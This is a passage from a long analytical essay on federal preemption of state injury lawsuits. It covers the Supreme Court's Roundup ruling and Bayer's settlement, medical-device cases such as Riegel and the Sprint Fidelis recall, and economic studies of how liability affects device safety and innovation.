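The majority also had to explain why the peanut farmers had won in *Bates*. It reasoned that their claims were about whether the product worked, which the EPA had not reviewed, while Durnell's were about safety, which the EPA had reviewed. This distinction preserves the most useful result of *Bates*, but it doesn't fit easily with the rest of the opinion. Dow also had to use its approved label, and a rule against recommending Strongarm for all peanut fields would also have changed that label. The distinction makes sense only if a label preempts state law because the agency has judged a particular risk, rather than because the company must use the label.

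Kavanaugh's strongest practical point was that Durnell's claim would unfairly punish Monsanto for doing what the government had told it to do. A company that adds an unapproved health warning may face federal penalties. Monsanto could have asked the EPA for permission to add a warning, but the agency did not think one was needed.

### Approval as "prima facie" evidence

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. They relied on a provision of FIFRA under which registration is never a defense to an offense under the act. Registration is only "prima facie evidence" that a pesticide and its label comply with the registration rules, meaning evidence that suffices unless someone rebuts it. Jackson argued that if an approved label can still be illegal, the approval cannot determine what the label must contain. In her view, the ban on misbranding determines that, and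 Missouri law enforces the same duty.

In 1999 the EPA approved Monsanto's label for a ready-to-use Roundup product. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and the label did not warn them. It penalized Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide, even though Monsanto had used the approved label.

The majority replied that the provision concerns only the EPA's own enforcement and called it a leftover from 1947, when registration was nearly automatic and proved little about a product. The government's lawyer had also assured the justices that the EPA does not penalize companies for using an approved label. Kavanaugh did not address the leaking bottle, which is hard to reconcile with that assurance.

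The two sides also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a warning without the EPA's prior approval. Jackson found at least six occasions on which the EPA had let companies add state-specific cancer warnings this way, as "minor modifications", and one of those companies belonged to Bayer, Monsanto's parent. Kavanaugh read the regulations as requiring approval for any warning about a hazard. He added that it would not matter if he were wrong, because being allowed to add a warning is different from being required to add one by federal law. That distinction is sound, but his argument assumes that FIFRA's general duty to give adequate warnings did not already require one.

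Jackson has the better reading of the registration provision, and *Bates* supports her. If approval of a label had been enough to preempt a warning claim, the Court would have had little reason to send the farmers' claims back to be compared with the federal standard. The majority has a better argument about what uniformity requires. Under Jackson's approach, one jury could demand a cancer warning and another could reject it on the same evidence, after an expert agency had decided that no warning was necessary.

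The Missouri and federal duties also may not match. FIFRA requires the EPA to weigh a pesticide's benefits, while Missouri allows a jury to weigh them but does not require it. Under *Bates*, Monsanto could have asked for a jury instruction on the federal standard. Jackson noted that it had not, and she would have held it to that choice.

Justice Thomas joined the majority but doubted that Congress may regulate how people use weedkiller in their own backyards, or let an agency write rules that carry criminal penalties. He also doubted that an agency's decision can preempt state law at all, since the Supremacy Clause refers to the Constitution, treaties and "Laws", and agencies do not pass laws. If the Court adopted that last view, companies could no longer rely on an approved label as Monsanto did. But nobody in the case had made the argument, and no other justice joined his opinion.

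### How well the federal safeguards work

Durnell argued that labels would fall behind the science if people could not sue. The majority answered with a list of safeguards. The EPA must review each registration every fifteen years. Companies must report new evidence of harm, and the agency can demand more data, order a new label or take a product off the market. Anyone can petition it to act and can challenge a refusal in court.

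The EPA has used some of these powers on glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified the chemical as "probably carcinogenic" to humans. The EPA commissioned new reviews and concluded again, in 2017 and 2019, that glyphosate was not likely to cause cancer in humans. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union do not consider it carcinogenic either. The cancer agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while regulators estimate the danger from the way people use it.

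The periodic review has worked less well. In 2020 the EPA repeated its view on cancer in an interim decision on glyphosate. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2022), a federal appeals court vacated the part on human health because the evidence did not support the agency's conclusion and the agency had not followed its own cancer-assessment guidelines. The EPA had itself written that the data could not settle whether glyphosate is linked to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, the disease Durnell had. The agency then withdrew the rest of the decision. In his opinion, Kavanaugh mentions the ruling only in a citation.

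The appeals court set aside the latest formal decision in the Supreme Court's account of the EPA's position, but it did not find that glyphosate causes cancer, and its ruling does not undo the work of regulators in other countries. The last full registration decision still standing in that account was from 1993, 33 years before the Supreme Court's ruling. Roundup's label stayed in force throughout and could still preempt a lawsuit. People can therefore persuade a court that the EPA's reasoning was inadequate and still be unable to sue over the missing warning.

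The EPA was also late in reviewing pesticides other than glyphosate. Congress had set an October 2022 deadline for the first round of reviews of older pesticides. When the EPA could not finish them all, Congress gave it four more years.

The duty to report depends on companies admitting what they know. In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found Roundup safe. Company documents disclosed in the lawsuits had suggested that Monsanto employees helped write it without being named as authors. This shows that lawsuits can uncover facts about the evidence that reporting rules had not. The retraction doesn't show that regulators were wrong about cancer, because they had many other studies to rely on.

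Petitions are weaker than the majority's description suggests. Under the regulation the majority cites, which J. J. Keller reprints, the EPA "may" evaluate a pesticide at the suggestion of any interested person, and it can take years to respond. In 2007 two environmental groups asked the agency to end the use of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to harm to children's brains. The EPA refused in 2017, and in 2021, nearly fourteen years after the petition, a federal appeals court ordered it to act.

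Even a quick and successful petition would not compensate anyone. It might put a warning on next year's bottles, much as the new Strongarm label protected the next year's peanuts. Someone who already has cancer needs money for treatment and lost wages, and FIFRA provides none.

### The settlement

Bayer proposed a nationwide settlement in February 2026, four months before the ruling. When the company sought final approval that September, tens of thousands of claims depended on the outcome, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Test of $7.25B Roundup Settlement In Missouri Court* (2026). A St. Louis judge approved the settlement on November 20, but opponents could still appeal.

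Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years, including $600 million for lawyers, to settle claims that its weedkiller Roundup caused cancer (Lieb, 2026, *Judge approves $7 billion settlement for Roundup weedkiller cancer claims*). Agricultural, industrial and turf workers with long exposure could receive an average of $165,000 if they developed an aggressive form of the cancer before age 60. People diagnosed at 78 or older would receive an average of $10,000.

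The larger sum is about 13% of what the jury awarded Durnell, but it may still be fair. Only about two dozen Roundup cases have reached a jury, Bayer won some of them, and the Supreme Court has now taken away Durnell's award. A claimant with a one-in-eight chance of winning $1.25 million could expect about $156,000 on average, without counting legal fees or years of waiting. The judge also thought Bayer might file for bankruptcy if he rejected the deal.

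The ruling made it much riskier to refuse the settlement. Goldfarb writes in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement* that most of the claims in the case had rested on failure to warn. Critics object that the deal binds people who have not yet become ill and gives them no chance of punitive damages, though it does offer them something. It covers future patients only if their exposure to Roundup began before the February proposal. Someone who first uses a glyphosate product now and develops lymphoma in 2040 will not be covered by the settlement and, unless the EPA changes its position, will not be able to claim that the label should have mentioned cancer.

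Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, but it has removed glyphosate from the versions it sells for lawns and gardens, where many of the claims arose. Liability therefore changed the product though the EPA had not required it to change. Whether that made anyone safer depends on who is right about glyphosate and on how risky the replacement chemicals are. If the regulators are right, the lawsuits forced Bayer to give up a useful product and pay billions of dollars for harm it did not cause.

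### Which claims remain

Roundup users can still bring claims that do not attack the label. The ruling gave Bayer a major victory but was no "silver bullet", as Feeley and Wind (2026), in *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'*, put it. The main kinds of pesticide claim now stand roughly as follows:

| Claim | After *Bates* (2005) | After *Durnell* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The product was badly designed or carelessly tested | Allowed | Allowed |
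| The company broke a written promise about the product | Allowed | Allowed |
| A sales agent made false statements in person | Allowed | Allowed |
| The label misstated how well the product works | Allowed if the state and federal duties match | Probably the same, where the EPA has not reviewed the claim |
| The label lacked a health warning that the EPA considered unnecessary | Allowed by most courts if the duties match | Barred |
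| The label lacked a warning about a health risk that the EPA never studied | Allowed if the duties match | Disputed |

The last row could matter most for future products. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the decision as barring claims for warnings that the EPA had found unnecessary after assessing the data. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, reads it more broadly, as barring all suits that seek cancer warnings on registered pesticides.

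Suppose a new weedkiller causes a lung disease that nobody thought to test for. An injured farmworker could still sue under the narrow reading, because the EPA made no judgment about that disease, but under the broad reading the approved label would protect the company. The narrow reading is better because only it explains why the peanut farmers won, though the majority's language about mandatory labels gives companies a serious argument for the broad one.

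The surviving claims may be hard to win. In October 2026, in the first Roundup verdict after the ruling, a Missouri jury sided with Bayer on claims of defective design, negligence and fraud. One verdict is weak evidence of how other trials will end. But the Supreme Court observed in *Bates* that most improvements in pesticide safety come from better warnings and instructions, because chemicals meant to kill living things are inherently dangerous. A ban on warning claims can therefore hurt injured people's cases more in this industry than in one where the main dispute is over design.

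Other industries may also benefit from *Durnell*. The majority listed several federal laws with similar clauses, and the law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. Whether it does may depend on how closely the relevant agency reviews those products' labels. If so, *Durnell* would be a weak precedent for the many labels that no agency individually approves before sale.

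### What legislatures have done

Some states tried to limit these suits before the Supreme Court did. In 2025 North Dakota and Georgia passed laws that treat a federally approved pesticide label as a sufficient health warning. Similar bills stalled that year in Iowa and Missouri. *Durnell* makes such laws less important for Roundup, but they could still protect a company if courts adopt the narrow reading and a plaintiff sues over a risk that the EPA never studied. They apply only in the states that pass them, and later legislatures can repeal them.

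House Republicans added a provision to a 2025 spending bill that would have stopped the EPA from approving labels inconsistent with its own health assessments. Negotiators dropped it in January 2026. Republicans disagree about pesticides, because some supporters of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement want tighter limits on them. Nearly seven in ten people supported greater restrictions in an April poll cited by the Washington Examiner. After *Durnell*, manufacturers no longer need such a provision to defeat most Roundup warning claims.

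Restoring the claims now requires an act of Congress. In July 2025, Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people injured by pesticides sue under federal law, a remedy FIFRA lacks. The bill would not let states write their own labels, and it has not become law.

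## Medical devices and the loss of injury claims

The preemption clause for pesticides covers only labels and packaging, so an injured farmworker can still sue over a badly designed product. The clause for medical devices covers anything that relates to safety or effectiveness, and many of the patients it affects have the device implanted in their bodies. Device makers have a better argument for preemption than pesticide makers do, because the FDA reviews the design, manufacture and label of the riskiest devices before anyone may sell them.

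### Why states regulated devices first

From 1938 federal law let the FDA act against mislabeled or contaminated devices but gave it no say over whether a new device went on sale. In 1970 the A.H. Robins Company introduced the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the uterus, and about 2.2 million American women used it over the next four years. In his testimony to Congress, *Medical Device Safety Act of 2009*, the law professor David Vladeck (2009) said the company had ignored its own experts, who wanted part of the device sealed to keep it from drawing bacteria into the uterus. A House report linked the device to 16 deaths by mid-1975, and a Senate report attributed 512 deaths to heart valves.

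California passed a law in 1970 requiring state approval of new medical devices, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on the subject. That year Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which gave the FDA authority over devices before they reached the market. Like the pesticide law, the act bars state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones.

Congress expected some state rules to survive. It let the FDA exempt stricter state rules from preemption, and the House report named California's rules as an example of what the agency should allow. By 1995 the FDA's regulations listed 22 exemptions, all for state rules on selling hearing aids. The FDA granted exemptions far less freely than the transportation secretary had under a similar power over boat rules.

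### Clearance and approval

The 1976 act sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages and examination gloves, which need only meet general rules. Class II includes powered wheelchairs, which may also have to meet performance standards. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, such as replacement heart valves.

A new Class III device ordinarily needs premarket approval. The maker sends the FDA its studies, a full description of the design and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The agency weighs the probable benefits against the probable harm, so it can allow a dangerous device for patients who have no better option. It once allowed a heart pump for children under a special procedure, although fewer than half of those who used it survived. After approval, the maker needs permission for any change that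 affects safety and must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused.

Congress could not pull every existing device off the market while the FDA reviewed it, so it let devices already on sale in 1976 stay. To prevent their makers from monopolizing the market, it also let companies sell new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours reviewing each device under this route, called 510(k) clearance, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, according to figures Stevens cited in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Clearance became the main route to market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave premarket approval to 32.

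### Why suits over cleared devices survived

In October 1982 Medtronic told the FDA that it wanted to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA cleared it on November 30. The agency warned in its letter that clearance did not "in any way denote official FDA approval" and that the company would break the law by suggesting otherwise. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with this lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. When she sued, Medtronic argued that the 1976 act barred her claims.

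The Supreme Court let the whole suit proceed. The vote was 9–0 on the design claim and 5–4 on the manufacturing and warning claims, according to the Federalist Society. The FDA had not required a particular design for the lead. It had found only that the lead resembled older ones, which nobody had formally reviewed for safety either. The agency's general rules on manufacturing and labeling did not displace state law, because they applied to almost every device and did not address any particular risk posed by this one.

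The Court also held that a parallel claim survives if the state duty is narrower than the federal one. Suppose federal law requires a company to test each wire, and Florida law lets an injured patient recover only if the company carelessly skipped the test. Florida law then requires less than federal law does. Stevens wrote that the threat of damages "merely provides another reason" to comply with the federal requirement.

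Justice Stephen Breyer cast the deciding vote for Lohr on the manufacturing and warning claims, but he agreed with the four dissenters that a duty enforced by a jury can be a state "requirement". Device makers lost the case, but they could argue in the next one that five justices supported preemption where the FDA had set specific requirements for a device.

### Why suits over approved devices failed

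In 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a catheter in his artery to 10 atmospheres, although its limit was 8 and its label warned against using it in arteries as calcified as his. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. A jury might well have blamed the doctor, but in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Riegel could not use New York law to challenge the catheter's design or label, because it had federal premarket approval.

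Justice Scalia reasoned that premarket approval, unlike clearance, is a safety review. The company must build the device almost exactly as its application describes, so the approved specifications are federal requirements. Scalia distrusted juries because they see only the patients a device has harmed, and he thought it perverse to give one jury more power over a catheter's design than a state's health officials have.

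In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg compared devices with drugs. Congress had required FDA review of new drugs since 1938, and patients had sued drug makers throughout, even though the review was at least as rigorous as the one for devices. She reasoned that the drug statute had no clause overriding state requirements because no state had set up its own approval system for drugs. She concluded that Congress wrote the device clause to override state approval systems like California's. In her view, a company with a sound product could still show the jury that the FDA had approved it, or prove that a particular claim conflicted with the approval.

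Scalia replied that Congress could have treated drugs and devices alike but wrote a preemption clause only for devices. That is a good answer about the text, but it does less to justify the result when a danger appears after approval, because the FDA can weigh only the evidence it has. Ginsburg noted that the case did not settle what should happen in that situation. At oral argument, Justice Anthony Kennedy asked whether a company had to tell the FDA if its own laboratory found a better design. Medtronic's lawyer did not think so and pointed to "marketplace incentives", according to the Congressional Research Service.

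The FDA had also changed its position on lawsuits. Its chief counsel wrote in 1997 that even thorough regulation can miss a device's problems and that preemption would remove "a significant layer of consumer protection". By 2004 the agency was telling courts that its approval set the maximum requirements for a device as well as the minimum.

*Riegel* left a gap in remedies while the federal rules stayed in force. The FDA could still refuse to approve a device, order a recall or refunds, and seek penalties against a company that broke the rules. But it could not make the company pay for a patient's surgery or lost wages.

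### How narrow the path for parallel claims became

Patients with approved devices could now sue only over conduct that also broke federal law, and the Supreme Court had already barred state-law claims that a company had deceived the FDA. In the mid-1980s the manufacturer AcroMed twice asked the FDA to clear a bone-screw device for spinal surgery, and the FDA refused both times. AcroMed and a consulting company, Buckman, then split the device into plates and screws, renamed the parts, and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA cleared them in 1986, and surgeons used them in spines, which the law allows. Patients later filed about 2,300 lawsuits, many alleging that the companies had deceived the FDA.

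In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims of fraud on the agency. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the FDA can punish fraud itself and must be free to decide how to do so. He warned that if juries could second-guess what a company disclosed, companies would send the FDA a "deluge" of information it didn't need, and new devices would reach patients later. Justice Stevens agreed that these patients should lose, since the FDA knew of the allegations and had left the screws on the market. But he objected that the majority's rule would deny patients a remedy even if the FDA had found fraud and removed the product.

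Together, *Riegel* and *Buckman* leave what a federal court in Minnesota called a "narrow gap". A patient must sue over conduct that violates federal law, but the claim must rest on a duty that exists independently under state law. In an example that lawyers gave an appeals court, the FDA's approval requires welds made at 400 degrees, and the company makes them at 300. A patient whose device breaks can sue, because state law already forbids careless manufacturing and the suit demands nothing that the FDA did not. If the company welds at 400 degrees and the device breaks anyway, *Riegel* bars the claim. If the company hides the broken devices from the FDA, *Buckman* may bar a claim over the failure to report them, because the duty to report to the agency comes from federal law alone.

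The patient also has to learn what temperature the company used. The FDA generally keeps manufacturing methods confidential. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state enough facts to make a claim plausible, and they usually have to do this before they can demand the company's documents.

### The Sprint Fidelis recall

The Sprint Fidelis was a Medtronic lead for implanted defibrillators, which detect a dangerous heart rhythm and correct it with a shock. The FDA had approved an earlier Medtronic lead system in 1993, and for later models the company filed supplements to that approval instead of new applications. It submitted the Sprint Fidelis, about a quarter thinner than the previous model, in November 2003, and the FDA approved it the following June. The FDA is supposed to judge a supplement by the same standard as an original application, so the new lead received the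 same protection from lawsuits.

Some of the leads cracked. A cracked lead can fail to deliver a shock the patient needs, or deliver shocks for no reason. Liz Fossum, a patient in Minnesota, received 54 of them, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic settles suits for $268M* (2010). Robert Hauser and colleagues at the Minneapolis Heart Institute found that the leads fractured more often than other types and warned Medtronic and the FDA.

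The patients' account of what Medtronic did next never went to trial, but the courts had to assume it was true when deciding whether to dismiss the suits. According to them, Medtronic told doctors that poor surgical technique might be to blame. In May 2007 it asked the FDA to approve changes that would make the lead more "robust", without mentioning the failures. The FDA approved the changes in July, and Medtronic kept selling leads of the old design. In September it filed more than 120 reports of problems, some of which the patients said it had delayed.

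Medtronic recalled the leads on October 15, 2007. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide, including 172,000 in the United States, according to the FDA. Medtronic told doctors in *Urgent Medical Device Information* that it had confirmed 665 fractures and identified five deaths to which a fracture might have contributed.

DOTmed reported that, in Medtronic's data, 97.7% of the leads still worked after 30 months, compared with 99.1% of the older model. The company said that the difference was not yet statistically significant. If the same difference held for all American patients with the leads, there would be about 2,400 extra failures in 30 months.

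The recall ended new implants but did little for people who already had the lead, because scar tissue makes removal risky. Medtronic advised most patients to leave it in. By 2010, at least 13 deaths had been linked to the lead, and the company attributed four of them to removal surgery.

### How the courts dismissed the suits

In January 2009 Judge Richard Kyle dismissed all 21 claims in the combined federal case. Patients like these, he wrote in *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2009), were sympathetic but "without remedy by operation of law". That October a Minnesota state judge dismissed more than 600 other suits, according to Medtech Insight's *Judge Wields Pre-emption To Dismiss Medtronic Fidelis Claims*. A federal appeals court upheld Kyle's decision in October 2010. Judge James Loken (2010), in *In re Medtronic*, went through the main claims:

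| What the patients alleged | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| Medtronic should have given stronger warnings | The FDA had approved the wording, and a state could not require more even if federal law allowed more |
| The design was dangerous | The FDA had weighed the risks of that design |
| Medtronic should have stopped selling the old version | The FDA had not told it to stop |
| The welding was defective | The patients named no specific federal requirement that Medtronic had broken |
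| Medtronic reported failures late | Only the federal government may enforce the duty to report |
| Medtronic broke its promise that the leads were safe | A jury would have had to contradict the FDA's finding |

The ruling on the old version is the hardest to defend on policy grounds. According to the patients, the FDA approved a better lead without learning from Medtronic why the company wanted it. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the agency compared the two versions and decided that new patients should keep getting the old one.

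Judge Michael Melloy dissented on the manufacturing claim. The patients had asked the FDA for the approval documents and received copies with the specifications blacked out, so they could not say which specification Medtronic had violated. Melloy would have ordered the release of full copies. He wrote that the court was dismissing more than 200 potentially good lawsuits "on a technicality".

Loken accepted that this argument could be strong in another case. But these patients had told Kyle that they did not need Medtronic's documents, and had conceded that the FDA doubtless approved the welding method. They also wanted damages for everyone who had the lead, including people whose leads still worked. Their lawyers had made a weak case for an exception, but a patient with a broken lead and a more careful lawyer would still face the secrecy Melloy described.

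### What the patients recovered

Medtronic announced a $268 million settlement on October 14, 2010, one day before the appeals court ruled in its favor. The patients' lawyers at Zimmerman Reed (2010) called the settlement "particularly unusual" because state and federal judges had both dismissed the cases. Medtronic could not be sure of winning the appeals, and a bill that would have revived the suits was still pending in Congress.

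The settlement covered 8,100 people, according to Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits*. That is an average of about $33,000 each, but the total included lawyers' fees, and patients had to repay Medicare, Medicaid and other insurers out of their shares, as Medtronic (2010) explained. If lawyers took a third, the average patient had about $22,000 left before those repayments. Some of the money was for people whose leads might fail later.

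It is hard to tell how much *Riegel* reduced these payments. In 2007, before that decision, Medtronic paid $114 million to settle about 2,700 suits over another line of defibrillators, or roughly $42,000 per suit. The Sprint Fidelis average was lower than that per person but higher per suit, at about $72,000, because the 8,100 people had filed only 3,700 suits. The injuries may also have differed.

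The patients clearly lost the right to a trial in which a jury would decide whether Medtronic had acted wrongly, and the company admitted nothing. They received money because Medtronic chose to settle while the law was still uncertain. A patient with the same injury who sued in the same court after the appeals ruling would have had much less bargaining power.

### The bill to reverse *Riegel*

Representative Frank Pallone and Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the 1976 act in the Senate, introduced the Medical Device Safety Act in 2009. It would have added a sentence to the preemption clause saying that the clause did not affect lawsuits for damages under state law. It would also have applied to pending suits, including those over the Sprint Fidelis. States still could not have written their own device regulations, so companies would have kept one national set of rules but lost their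 protection from these lawsuits.

Vladeck, who supported the bill, told a House subcommittee about Joshua Oukrop, a college student who died on a bicycle ride in Utah in 2005 when his Guidant defibrillator short-circuited. Guidant had corrected the flaw in 2002 but kept selling its old stock, and it had received 25 reports of the same failure by the time Oukrop died. Vladeck argued that without the threat of lawsuits, companies have less reason to fix or disclose such defects, and patients, insurers and the government pay for the injuries.

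Guidant did all this before *Riegel*, when many courts still allowed such suits, so the case is poor evidence that liability would have prevented his death. It is better evidence that federal enforcement can leave patients uncompensated. In 2011 Guidant paid more than $296 million in criminal fines and forfeitures for misleading the FDA about its defibrillators. The money went to the government, so patients could not use it to pay for surgery.

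Opponents of the bill shared Scalia's distrust of juries, and the American Tort Reform Association called it "little more than an economic stimulus for personal injury lawyers". They also argued that recalls were rare and that competition already pushed companies to improve their devices. But competition is weak protection for patients who cannot inspect a device or safely replace it. Their most serious worry was that lawsuits would discourage companies from developing new devices. But drug companies had developed new products for decades while facing lawsuits, which suggests that liability need not stop innovation.

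The Congressional Research Service suggested, as a compromise, a compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries, which pays people without requiring them to prove fault. A levy of about 6% on the price of a defibrillator, which cost around $25,000, would have raised as much as the Sprint Fidelis settlement, which came to about $1,560 for each lead implanted in the United States. A fund would still have to decide whether the device or the patient's existing heart disease caused the harm, and it would not give patients access to company documents as a lawsuit can.

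The bill had a subcommittee hearing, and its wording went into a broader FDA bill in 2010. Congress passed neither.

### Device claims since the bill failed

*Riegel* is still the law, and the Supreme Court relied on it in *Durnell* this year. Lower courts have applied it broadly, finding preemption in about 77% of the 75 early cases in one study. But they disagree about how much a patient must prove and when. In *Bausch v. Stryker*, decided two months after the Sprint Fidelis ruling, the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a suit over an approved hip implant to proceed. It held that a violation of the FDA's general manufacturing rules could support a parallel claim and that the patient did not have to cite confidential specifications in her complaint.

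Courts also disagree about whether patients can sue a company for failing to report device injuries to the FDA on time. Federal appeals courts in New Orleans and San Francisco have allowed these claims on the theory that the company failed to warn doctors, who might have learned of the danger from the agency. The claims are available only where state law recognizes a duty to report to the FDA. The San Francisco court had assumed that Arizona law did, but Arizona's supreme court held in 2018 that it did not. Whether a patient can sue over a broken device can therefore depend on where the patient lives.

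Patients whose devices went through 510(k) clearance are in a much stronger position. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 Americans with a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared but never fully reviewed, or roughly $300,000 each. That was about nine times the Sprint Fidelis average. The injuries differed, since all of these patients had needed surgery to replace the implant, while many people in the Sprint Fidelis suits still had working leads. But the hip patients could also credibly threaten to take a design claim to a jury, which people with approved devices could no longer do under the law.

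## Statistical studies of what changed when liability or state rules were removed

Comparing the Sprint Fidelis and hip-implant settlements can't show how much money preemption cost patients. Economists try to answer such questions by following many products or companies and comparing those that a legal change affected with those it didn't. Their studies of medical devices, small aircraft and mortgages found different effects, largely because different people were able to prevent the harm.

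### How a difference-in-differences study works

Suppose a court ruling ends most lawsuits over one kind of device, and serious injuries from that device then rise from 100 a year to 150. Over the same period, injuries from similar devices that the ruling did not affect rise from 80 a year to 110, perhaps because doctors are treating more patients. Subtracting that increase of 30 from the first device's increase of 50 leaves 20 injuries a year that the ruling may have caused, rather than the 50 that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it takes the difference between two changes.

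The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years. Parallel trends make the assumption more plausible, but they can't rule out another event that affected only one group around the time of the ruling, such as a new surgical technique.

The comparison group may also respond to the ruling. If a company cuts a safety team that worked on both kinds of device, injuries rise in both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's hides the harm. Lawyers looking for clients prompt some of the injury reports that device studies count, so reports could fall after lawsuits end even if just as many patients get hurt.

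### What device makers and doctors did after *Riegel*

In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) examined whether companies took advantage of *Riegel*, the 2008 ruling that protected only devices with premarket approval. They compared approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after the ruling. Companies that make low-risk devices gain less from immunity because they have fewer lawsuits to fear. Approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to those in the low-risk categories, as one would expect if the threat of lawsuits had been holding high-risk devices back.

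This could help or harm patients. Someone who needs a heart valve may benefit from having more to choose from, but a faulty one can kill. The study's main weakness as evidence on preemption is that it measured approvals and treatment but not injuries.

Doctors also changed how they used devices, which suggests that *Riegel* shifted liability from manufacturers toward doctors. A patient who can't sue the manufacturer has more reason to sue the doctor. That may make doctors more careful in choosing and using devices, but they can't fix manufacturing defects such as a bad weld inside a sealed lead.

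Opponents of the bill to reverse *Riegel* worried that lawsuits discourage new devices. Galasso and Luo (2024) tested this in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, using data on 45 leading device companies between 1995 and 2020. The data included 37 sets of consolidated federal lawsuits, with about 215,000 individual cases. They compared each company's record in a product category during a lawsuit with its record in that category in other years, and with records in categories where nobody had sued.

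The worry was partly right. In a typical year without a lawsuit, a company had about a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device in one of these categories. During a lawsuit, the chance fell to about 22%. It also fell for competitors in the same category, by about half as much. The suits lasted around seven years on average, and applications recovered by about the second year after they ended.

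The slowdown did not spread to the companies' other products, and their patenting did not decline. Companies apparently kept inventing but waited to sell their new inventions. One likely reason is that a redesign can help plaintiffs argue that the old design was defective. Liability can therefore harm patients, who may wait years for a better device while the company defends the old one in court.

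Galasso and Luo used *Riegel* to test whether preemption reduced lawsuits, comparing devices subject to premarket approval with cleared devices that had generated many injury reports. After 2008, the yearly chance of being in litigation fell by about three percentage points more for the devices subject to premarket approval, so preemption reduced lawsuits even though plaintiffs' lawyers looked for ways around it.

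They also used this drop to estimate how lawsuits affect new products. The estimate has the expected direction but is impossibly large, since it implies that a lawsuit lowers the chance of an application by 141 percentage points. A likely explanation is that *Riegel* also encouraged companies that had not been sued, by reducing the threat of future suits, and the calculation attributes this effect to the few lawsuits that disappeared. Their figures imply that the chance of a new application rose by about four percentage points relative to the comparison group, which is plausible and consistent with what Gentry and McMichael found.

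Devices introduced during a lawsuit had fewer reported problems than earlier ones, and a smaller share of those problems were injuries or deaths. Devices introduced after the lawsuit did even better. Companies also filed more patents on safety features while a suit was pending. The main weakness is that Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so reports could have fallen because fewer patients received the newer devices.

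These safety results compare devices from before, during and after lawsuits, not from before and after *Riegel*. They support the view that lawsuits push companies toward safer designs, but they do not show that devices with premarket approval became more dangerous once most lawsuits over them ended. Gentry and McMichael did not measure that either.

Lawsuits also depend on what people can find out. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of some medical devices file summary reports of malfunctions and injuries in a database that the public could not see, and it received 5.8 million of them. Galasso and Luo found that public reports predicted lawsuits but hidden ones did not. Liability is therefore likely to deter a danger much less when only the company and its regulator know about it.

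### Lighter review with more exposure to lawsuits

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) provides the best recent evidence for deregulating medical devices. It examines what happened when the FDA moved types of device into a lower risk class between 1980 and 2015. It compares them with similar devices that stayed in their class, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved later.

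When devices such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing moved from Class II to Class I, their makers no longer needed clearance before selling a new model. Rogers found that more companies entered the market and that the prices of procedures using the devices fell. Hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than he would have expected without the change.

This is not evidence that removing liability is safe, because in Rogers's account the companies' liability increased. Clearance had given them a partial defense in court, and they lost it when the FDA stopped reviewing their products. Preemption under *Riegel*, by contrast, kept the federal review and removed most of the lawsuits.

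Two further findings suggest that lawsuits caused the improvement. Safety improved more at large companies, which have assets to lose, than at small ones, which can go bankrupt instead of paying. And safety did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, whose makers had already lost the defense.

The timing fits this explanation less well. The main analysis covers 56 device types that the FDA deregulated after 1996, the year the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue over a cleared pacemaker lead. Rogers notes that some Class II devices kept some protection from lawsuits after that ruling, but many companies making the 56 types may have had little protection left to lose.

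The size of the effect also depends heavily on the comparison group. Rogers's preferred estimate is a drop of 1.77 reported hospitalizations a year per device type, but his other comparison groups give drops of 1.12 and 3.39. The deregulated devices averaged only 0.14 before the change, so the preferred estimate is possible only if hospitalizations in the comparison group rose by at least 1.6. Most of the estimated drop is therefore an increase in the comparison group that the deregulated devices avoided.

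Rogers also studied 12 types of device that moved from Class III to Class II, including spinal fusion devices and soft contact lenses. These moves made approval much easier but, by his account, left companies' protection from lawsuits in place. Patents and applications for new devices more than doubled.

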